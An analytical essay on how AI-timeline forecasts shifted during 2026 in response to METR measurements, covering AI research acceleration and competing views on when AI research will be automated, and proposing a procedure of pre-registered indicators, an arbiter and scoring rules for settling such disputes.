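In April 2026, the AI Futures Project moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. METR had revised its time-horizon measurements and added several new models, which continued the fast trend of the previous two years. Kokotajlo cut the estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut it to 4.5 months.

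Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon that an Automated Coder would need, at an 80% success rate, from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 seemed so impressive. Getting from one year to three takes about 1.6 doublings, so with steady four-month doublings this change would bring the date about six months closer. Perhaps a third of Kokotajlo's revision therefore came from an impression of one model.

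Opus 4.6 also surprised Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress and now works at METR. On 14 January, when the best model had a 50% time horizon of about five hours, Cotra predicted that the longest at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be below 40 hours. In February, METR estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

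In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) did not take the 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 literally, because METR had few tasks long enough to test such a model. But Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. With ten months of the year left, Cotra abandoned the January forecast and guessed that the year-end figure would be over 100 hours. Cotra also warned that METR might struggle to build tasks hard enough to measure it.

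### New yardsticks in August

By August the team was less happy with basing its model on time horizons. Nobody knew what time horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite one would be enough, and people disagreed strongly about how sharply the trend would curve upwards. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* added AI companies' revenue and coding uplift (the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers) as alternatives.

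The simple version of the uplift method assumes that AI's contribution, measured as uplift minus 1, doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's median estimates for its three inputs were an uplift of 2x today, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20x for an Automated Coder. AI's contribution therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19) ≈ 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. That gives a date of May 2028.

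The result depends heavily on the first number, which is the one METR had been trying to measure. Keeping Kokotajlo's other two estimates gives these dates:

| Uplift in August 2026 | Basis | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04x | Low end of METR's follow-up | April 2030 |
| 1.2x | High end of METR's follow-up | May 2029 |
| 2x | Kokotajlo's median | May 2028 |
| 4x | Average in an Anthropic staff survey | September 2027 |

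Kokotajlo treated 1.04x as roughly a lower bound because of the selection problem. The doubling time came partly from Anthropic's surveys, in which reported uplift had risen from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. The team accepted that employees probably exaggerate, but pointed out that a constant bias would not create such rapid growth. This is reasonable if employees always exaggerate by the same factor. But the developers in METR's trial also believed they had a 1.25x speedup, when AI had slowed them down. If something similar was true at Anthropic, the growth rate calculated from the surveys doesn't mean much.

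With all three methods combined, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved to November 2027 and Lifland's to January 2030, each about half a year earlier than in April. Brendan Halstead, who works on the model with them, gave January 2029. The decision that month to assume no deliberate slowdown may account for some of the change. The team was "somewhat more confident", partly because time horizons, uplift and revenue all gave similar dates.

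The team also regraded *AI 2027* and found that events were moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. In February it had put the pace on the scenario's measurable predictions at 65%, an average of widely varying results. OpenAI's annualised revenue had reached about $20 billion, slightly more than predicted. But on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, the scenario predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, and it reached only 74.5%. Lifland and Kokotajlo also judged AI's contribution to software research to be behind schedule, mainly because they had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025.

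### METR's estimate that progress had doubled

On 5 November, METR published its assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Brinsa, most of the METR staff who worked on it judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks.

The main public evidence was Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines scores on many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny reports that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

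METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. The AI Futures Project worked out that AI was speeding up overall progress by 1.7x. Taking 80% of the increase above 1 gives about the same figure, and shows how much depends on the choice of analysis:

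| Analysis | Total acceleration | Part due to AI, at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest alternative | 1.1x | 1.08x |
| Models from all developers | 1.4x | 1.32x |
| Main estimate | 1.9x | 1.72x |
| Highest alternative | 2.9x | 2.52x |

The 80% is harder to check than the doubling because Anthropic's redactions include METR's reasons for attributing the acceleration to AI, as Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but had not seen the full report.

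Cotra also explained why a doubling of overall progress would be more dramatic than it sounds. Progress comes partly from more training compute and partly from better algorithms. If each contributes half and compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithmic progress has to triple for the total to double (0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2). Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.

Better algorithms in turn need researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power stays on trend, the speedup in labour must be the square of the speedup in algorithms, which puts it between 4x and 9x. Ideas also get harder to find when researchers use them up faster. Cotra therefore roughly estimated that AI must be making each researcher about ten times as fast. Anthropic's staff had informally reported 12x.

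### Five days to a new forecast

In the AI Futures Project's forecast of 10 November, all the forecasters thought a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. In November, the forecasters also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to outperform top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks would arrive before 2028. Lifland and colleagues called METR's report the biggest single influence.

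In November, an AI-driven speedup of 1.7x in AI research put reality five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In August, the team had thought reality was behind the scenario. The two comparisons are compatible because the August one covered many kinds of prediction, including benchmarks and company valuations, while the November one covered only how much AI accelerates AI research. But the team's view of AI's contribution to research did reverse, since in February it had judged that contribution to be behind schedule.

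The team tried several ways of turning METR's estimate into a date. Extending recent progress in a straight line gave July or September 2027. Extrapolating Anthropic's figures for how many research tasks it had automated gave late 2027, and extrapolating employees' reported speedup gave mid-2028.

The team also ran its full model and kept only the simulated futures in which AI was speeding up progress by 1.7x in November 2026. In those futures, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. This is the least convincing of the methods. In Kokotajlo's version of the model, the chance of a speedup of at least 1.7x was less than 4%, so the filtered forecast relies on unusual futures that the model may simulate badly. Filtering also treats 1.7x as exact, although METR's range was wide.

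Suppose someone accepted the 4% probability of a speedup that large, and thought METR would report a doubling 60% of the time if the speedup was that large and 10% of the time if it wasn't. After the report, they should give the large speedup a probability of 0.024/(0.024 + 0.096) = 20%. The surprising result would give them at least as much reason to doubt the measurement as to believe it. The forecasters could reasonably end up well above 20%, because they had never fully trusted their model and had other evidence. But they wrote quickly because they thought the subject was urgent, warned of possible errors, and could not settle on an explanation of where the model had gone wrong.

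### A researcher who changed direction twice

Karthik Tadepalli wrote an explainer that largely endorsed METR's findings. Two weeks later, Tadepalli was much less comfortable with that position (*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, 2026).

One reason was computing power for experiments. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute, but not in experimental compute. Under a model by Greenblatt, if Anthropic had increased its experimental compute at twice the usual rate, overall progress would have been 1.24 times as fast with no extra help from AI. Such an increase is quite plausible, because a company whose researchers suddenly become more productive has an obvious reason to give them more compute.

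Tadepalli also doubted the reported speedups, which Anthropic's staff had given by reacting with emoji in Slack polls. The explainer used a speedup of 7x. In the model behind it, working seven times as fast is equivalent to having 7² = 49 times as many people, so Anthropic should rather lose 98% of its researchers than its AI. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. By the same arithmetic, that is a speedup of only 1.3x. OpenAI's researchers work at a different company and were comparing new AI with slightly older AI, but the difference between 1.3x and 7x is still large enough to make the Slack polls hard to trust.

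Even if METR was right, it measured only progress towards automating AI research. Many people with later forecasts accept that AI may automate AI research soon, but expect other obstacles before superintelligence, such as a lack of data from other fields. Tadepalli observed that METR's report gives them no reason to change their minds about those obstacles.

Tom Davidson, whose own model the *AI 2027* team had once criticised, made a similar distinction in *Updates from METR report* (2026). He moved strongly towards expecting AI to automate AI research soon, but only moderately towards expecting progress then to accelerate into superintelligence. A doubling without extra computing power is evidence against the view that labour alone can barely speed up progress, but it doesn't show whether computing power will become a bottleneck later.

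A comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts on the forum LessWrong, offered a different explanation for the acceleration. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through problems at length. Anthropic's models sped up similarly in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so Anthropic may have got the same benefit from reasoning models later. This is partly consistent with METR's view that other factors mattered more in late 2025. If the explanation is right, Anthropic's progress should now continue at its new speed, but if AI is causing the acceleration, progress should keep accelerating.

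Some people who had forecast later dates moved them much earlier. Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away, but in November he expected AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030. Patel's essay *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* gave AI's rapid progress in mathematics as a major reason, so evidence other than a benchmark index could also change a forecaster's mind.

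### How this compares with argument

| What happened | Forecast | Change | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of argument in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study | Median probability of AI catastrophe | 25% to 20% among the worried, 0.10% to 0.12% among sceptics | Two months |
| titotal's bug report | Median of the *AI 2027* timelines model | Nine months later | Weeks |
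| Faster time horizons, 2026 | Kokotajlo's and Lifland's Automated Coder medians | About one and a half years earlier | Three months |
| METR's acceleration estimate | Kokotajlo's date for a Superhuman AI Researcher | At least a year earlier | Five days |
| METR's acceleration estimate | Lifland's date for a Superhuman AI Researcher | At least two years earlier | Five days |

(The last row is an inference. Lifland's August median for the Automated Coder was January 2030, and the team expects the Superhuman AI Researcher to come after it.)

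New measurements changed forecasts faster and more than criticism did. The comparison isn't entirely fair, though, because the 2023 participants were forecasting catastrophe, and a benchmark result would hardly have affected those forecasts. Argument can also change people's views a lot when it comes gradually from colleagues they trust, as it probably did for Lifland before 2025.

The measurements also narrowed disagreement most among forecasters who already agreed on how to interpret them. In August, Kokotajlo, Halstead and Lifland's median dates for the Automated Coder spanned 26 months. In November, using a shared model that linked research speedups to dates, all three put the more advanced milestone in 2027. Tadepalli saw the same report and ended up further from them than before.

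### Who decides which measurements count

A sceptic could object that the forecasters chose the evidence that moved them. The AI Futures Project relied mainly on time horizons in April, preferred uplift in August, and gave most weight to METR's acceleration estimate in November. Each change had a sensible reason, but a team that can choose among this many measures could find support for many different dates.

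METR also made choices about what to emphasise. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues that METR should have based its headline time-horizon result on tasks closer to real engineering work, and that the result would then have had much less impact. Of the 170 tasks in METR's set, 66 take a person 30 seconds or less and only seven are complex AI research problems. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redrew METR's November graph with different models and trend lines. A jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, also fitted the data well.

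The choice of comparison can matter as much as the choice of data. In February, METR's measured time horizons were growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the 2025 timelines model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the mistaken curve on the *AI 2027* website. A supporter and a critic could therefore have drawn opposite conclusions from the same results.

However, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures by April, so the case for acceleration does not depend on one carefully chosen index. It attributed the acceleration to reasoning models. The evidence is weaker on AI's role in speeding up research and on how long that will last.

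Tadepalli called people's updates "suspiciously asymmetric", but this does not describe the AI Futures Project very well. During 2025, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI moved two years later and Lifland's moved four years later. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thought forecasters had moved too late. In documentation for a new model six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had already estimated a speedup of at least 1.5x. If METR's report moved people mainly because they trusted METR more than Anthropic, their reaction is defensible, but the figure of about 2x should not have surprised them so much. Even so, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 slightly below 50%.

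The team recorded in its August model how unlikely a 1.7x speedup seemed, so outsiders could see that the measurement was a surprise. But nobody had written down how far such a result should move the date, or what result would move it back, so no one can separate the effect of METR's data from the effect of the five days spent deciding what the data meant.

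## A worked procedure for one live dispute: when AI research will be automated

Ege Erdil, a Google DeepMind researcher who used to work at Epoch AI, saw the same year of rapid progress as the AI Futures Project but still expects automation to take much longer. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a podcast from late November, he gave 2040 as his median date for "full automation". Kokotajlo thought it slightly more likely than not that AI would fully automate AI research in 2027.

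### Erdil's case and the reply to it

Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, began by extrapolating revenue. The world's remote workers earn very roughly $20 trillion a year, so AI that replaced them all might bring in a similar amount. If the revenue of Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, kept growing at a constant rate, it would reach that level in seven or eight years. But Erdil expected growth to slow, as it did for internet companies. Their revenue doubled every year in the 1990s but, after inflation, has doubled at most twice since.

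Erdil reached a similar answer by comparing chips with brains. He assumed that AI would at first need at least as much computing power as the people it replaced. In late 2024, Nvidia's data-centre chips could together perform about 4 × 10²¹ operations per second, while all human brains combined might manage 10²⁵. If the world spent $10 trillion a year on chips, they would, on current trends, comfortably overtake brains in about 20 years.

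AI could get there much sooner if it improved its own software without needing many more chips, which researchers call a software-only singularity. In 2025 Erdil gave this about a 10% chance within a decade. A researcher's job is messier than writing code, so Erdil thought it would be about as hard to automate as other remote work. Research also needs data and computing power for experiments, and many improvements work only at large scale, so small experiments won't reveal them. Erdil admitted that these arguments were "not very strong", and thought a software-only singularity was about as likely as not if they were wrong.

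In the podcast, Kokotajlo replied that once AI had automated AI research, today's weaknesses, such as needing far more data than a person does, would disappear fairly quickly. That is a good answer to people who treat those weaknesses as permanent, but it doesn't explain how AI would come to automate the research in the first place.

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosted the debate, had addressed that gap a few days earlier in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026). Patel argued that AI research, like mathematics, has many results that a computer can check, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen. Patel also paid for a study comparing training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress than better model designs did, but the data improved mainly through filtering and synthetic text, which machine-learning researchers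 can produce without expertise in other fields. Part of Erdil's data bottleneck may therefore be a shortage of labour that AI could supply.

One critic, Cindy Wu, answered that finding a measure AI can't game is most of the work. The rejected papers by the CRUX project's AI agents support Wu. Limited computing power is also still a problem for Kokotajlo's side. O'Shei (2026) points out in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits* that engineers who write code several times faster still have to wait for chips to test their ideas.

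### Two milestones and a smaller gap

Kokotajlo's 2027 and Erdil's 2040 are 13 years apart, but they are dates for different events. Kokotajlo's is for the automation of AI research, and Erdil's is probably for the automation of all remote work, as in the 2025 essay. The podcast has one closer comparison. Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at around 20%, and Kokotajlo put it at more than 50%.

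The two had already come closer over three years. In Habryka's *AI Timelines*, a written dialogue from 2023, Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil gave medians of 4, 13 and 40 years until AI could do 99% of fully remote jobs. Erdil's median was therefore about 2063, and by April 2025 it had moved to roughly 2045. Erdil's probability of a software-only singularity also rose, from 10% within a decade to 10–20% within three years. At a steady yearly rate, 10% in a decade is about 3% in three years, so this is a three- to sixfold increase, although the wording changed slightly. It is hard to tell how much of this came from argument and how much from watching AI improve.

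Patel had expected more disagreement, and reports that both guests thought even the lower probability justified serious planning. But Erdil also thinks it is too early to pause AI development, so the remaining gap still matters.

### An illustrative procedure

Neither Kokotajlo nor Erdil has agreed to the procedure below, and its costs are rough guesses.

| Step | Failure it guards against | Cost in time and access |
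|---|---|---|
| 1. Agree on a definition | Arguing about different milestones | Two days each |
| 2. Choose four indicators that resolve by December 2027 | Waiting until 2040 for an answer | A week, mostly spent rejecting questions |
| 3. Record each side's probability for each indicator, and its forecast under each outcome | Testing something on which both sides agree, or which neither cares about | An afternoon each |
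| 4. Name an arbiter | Each side judging its own test | A few weeks of the arbiter's time, and access to confidential results |
| 5. Have an outside team audit both models | Bugs, and guesses that look like data | Two people for a month, with all the code and inputs |
| 6. Revise the forecasts if necessary, then register the table | Misremembered predictions | An hour |
| 7. Run the tests and publish every result | Awkward results disappearing | About $30,000 of model use for one indicator, and half a year of somebody's work for another |
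| 8. Score the predictions and ask for new forecasts | Nobody knowing whether anyone moved | A day, and some embarrassment |

The two sides might define AI research as automated when a leading company could stop all human research work for six months and its progress would slow by less than a tenth. This is stricter than the AI Futures Project's Superhuman AI Researcher milestone, which a company could reach while its human researchers still contributed a lot. Both sides would forecast the chance of meeting the stricter definition by the end of 2029, and separately give dates for the automation of remote work.

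These four indicators would bear on different parts of the argument:

- **Open-ended research.** AI agents write papers on ten unpublished research questions, and reviewers who don't know which papers are by AI accept at least four.
- **Acceleration beyond computing power.** An evaluator finds that a leading company is improving its models at least three times as fast as in 2024–25, after subtracting the effect of extra chips for both training and experiments.
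- **Unfamiliar video games.** An AI plays 20 unreleased games as well as a typical person after the same number of hours of practice.
- **Revenue.** Nvidia's revenue at least doubles in a year, which Erdil doubted would keep happening.

In 2023, all three participants in the dialogue said they would move towards earlier dates if AI became much better at transferring what it learned from one kind of game to another. Erdil now expects AI to be able to beat any game on Steam, a large online shop, by the end of 2027. The two sides therefore no longer disagree about whether AI will win at games, though they might still disagree about whether it will learn them as fast as a person does.

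PostTrainBench, a test of how well AI can improve another model, is probably a poor choice, though it seems an obvious one, because both sides would presumably expect scores to keep rising. According to the newsletter Import AI (2026), the best score rose from 9.9% in September 2025 to 23.2% in March 2026 and 44.7% in August. Opus 5 set the latest record with specialised software and scored more than ten points lower without it, so the two sides could also argue about whether the result was due to the model or the software.

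The acceleration test is the most relevant and the hardest to run. METR's November assessment of Anthropic took about 27 person-weeks, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence. Erdil works for one of Anthropic's competitors, so Anthropic is unlikely to show him its internal data. The arbiter would have to examine the data on behalf of both sides and announce only whether the company had crossed the threshold. METR could run this test, but someone else should be the arbiter, because the two sides already disagree about what METR's last result means.

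A result in December would also come too late to be much use if AI automates research in mid-2027. The research and video-game tests should therefore run in May as well, with separate predictions for each date.

### What an audit might find

Auditors could backcast the AI Futures Model, as titotal did with its predecessor. Erdil's forecast is mostly prose, so they would first have to turn it into a calculation. A simplified version starts from the $100 billion or so that the world spent on Nvidia's chips in 2024. Reaching $20 trillion means growing 200-fold, or about 7.6 doublings. Suppose the first doubling takes a year, and the growth rate then falls by a fixed percentage with each doubling:

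| Fall in growth rate per doubling | Years to reach $20 trillion |
|---|---|
| None | 8 |
| 10% | 11 |
| 20% | 18 |
| 30% | 33 |

Erdil preferred a figure of around 30% and acknowledged that it affects the date, though he thought any slowdown would give a forecast of several decades. In this simplified version, a 10% slowdown doesn't give a forecast that long. The old *AI 2027* model relied on a very similar guess. An audit couldn't determine which guess is right, but it would show both men how much of their disagreement came from a single number with little data behind it.

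### One indicator, carried through both outcomes

The research indicator shows how the table would work. The two forecasters here are invented, and so are their numbers.

| | Early forecaster | Late forecaster | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that reviewers accept at least four of the ten papers | 70% | 20% | |
| AI research automated by the end of 2029: forecast today | 70% | 20% | 50 points |
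| Forecast if they accept at least four | 82% | 40% | 42 points |
| Forecast if they accept fewer | 42% | 15% | 27 points |

Both people's forecasts are consistent. The arbiter would check this before registering the table. The expected gap after the test is about 33 points, calculated the same way as for the 2023 cruxes.

Suppose reviewers accept five papers. The late forecaster doubles their estimate to 40% and the early one raises theirs to 82%, so they are still 42 points apart. A common scoring rule squares the difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better. The early forecaster scores 0.3² = 0.09 on the indicator and the late one scores 0.8² = 0.64.

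If reviewers accept only two papers, the early forecaster has to lower their estimate from 70% to 42%, while the late forecaster barely changes theirs. The gap shrinks to 27 points, and the early forecaster scores 0.49 and the late one 0.04. An early forecaster who expects the test to succeed has the most to lose from it, which is a reason to take their participation seriously.

Neither forecaster should update fully on the result, because ten papers is a small sample. Agents whose papers deserved acceptance 30% of the time would still get four or more accepted in about 35% of such tests. The reviewers should also assess human papers on the same questions. If they reject nearly all of those as well, the reviewing was too harsh and the arbiter should declare the test void.

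### Tools that already exist

Much of this procedure has precedents. The 2023 dialogue took three hours and ended with each participant estimating how much various milestones would change their dates. Habryka regretted having too little time to go deeper. Comparing those estimates with how the participants changed their dates when milestones arrived would be an easy first step, and would show how far to trust a new table.

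Conditional trees are a more systematic way of finding indicators. An interviewer asks an expert which earlier events would most change their forecast, then which events would change their forecast of those, and so on until they reach questions that resolve soon. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters and produced 75 questions about AI risk for *Conditional Trees*. Eight superforecasters then judged how much they would learn from the answers about human extinction by 2100. On average, the questions resolving in 2030 were rated nine times as informative as popular AI questions from two forecasting platforms. This is encouraging evidence about the questions, but it relies on superforecasters predicting their own reactions to the answers, and it doesn't show that two opponents would converge. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) put ten such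 questions to the public.

A tree built from one side's view may also make little sense to the other. *All forecasting is conditional forecasting* suggests borrowing your opponent's breakdown of the problem and filling in your own probabilities. Erdil did something like this in 2023. He said he would roughly agree with Cotra if he fully accepted the models that she and Kokotajlo used, but he gave only a 50% chance that such a model had captured most of what mattered. This showed where they disagreed more clearly than another argument about the model's inputs would have.

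Bets give people a reason to state what they believe. The invented forecasters could trade a ticket that pays $1,000 if the research test succeeds. At a price of $450, each would expect to gain $250. But the bet would show only that one puts the chance of success above 45% and the other below it, not what the result means for 2029. Bets may be more useful to onlookers. In the 2023 dialogue, Cotra cited the researcher Paul Christiano's bets on self-driving cars as one reason to doubt that something is only a few years away just because someone can see how to build it.

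Bounties have a good record of changing models, as the corrections from titotal and Johnson show. But a bounty pays for finding mistakes, so it suits the audit better than the dispute.

*About FRI* describes the Forecasting Research Institute's panels of experts and skilled forecasters, including the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which questions the same people repeatedly. Such a panel could also forecast the four indicators, which would show whether either side was an outlier. Its forecasts probably wouldn't bring the two sides much closer, since participants in the institute's 2023 study expected them to converge little even if superforecasters' views shifted.

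For questions that resolve too late to reward accurate forecasts, *Improving judgments of existential risk* proposes reciprocal scoring, in which top forecasters predict each other's judgments. Across a whole field, this could reward people for guessing the consensus, but it would be a useful check between two opponents. Each could predict how the other will fill in the table before seeing it, and a prediction that was far off would mean that whoever made it had misunderstood the other's view.

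### When someone reinterprets the result

This procedure won't stop forecasters from explaining a result away, as Kahneman and Treisman did. If the agents fail, the forecaster who expects early automation can say that companies have better models in private. If they succeed, the one who expects it later can say that the questions were too similar to the training data.

A recorded table can't stop forecasters from explaining away a result, but like any registered update rule, it lets readers see when they do. If the agents fail and the early forecaster announces 65% instead of the recorded 42%, he has to explain a 23-point gap. To make excuses harder to invent, each side should also list beforehand the faults that would make it ignore a result. For example, the early forecaster could insist on testing companies' private models or accept that the test counts without them.

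Other news during the year may change either person's forecast before the result arrives, which makes it harder to tell how much the result itself moved them. The arbiter should therefore ask for new forecasts the day before announcing it. The table then gives a multiplier for the new odds instead of a final probability. In the example, success raises the early forecaster from 70% to 82%, which nearly doubles the odds, and failure cuts the odds to about 31% of what they were. If other news had already raised the forecast to 76%, success should raise it to about 86% and failure should lower it to about 50%, provided the news hadn't changed what the test means.

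Sometimes the excuse will be right, for example if the agents fail because of a software fault that nobody thought to list. Kahneman's protocol sensibly requires anyone who rejects a result to propose another experiment. The early forecaster could keep the 65% while somebody fixes the fault and repeats the test, but would have to register a new row of the table first.
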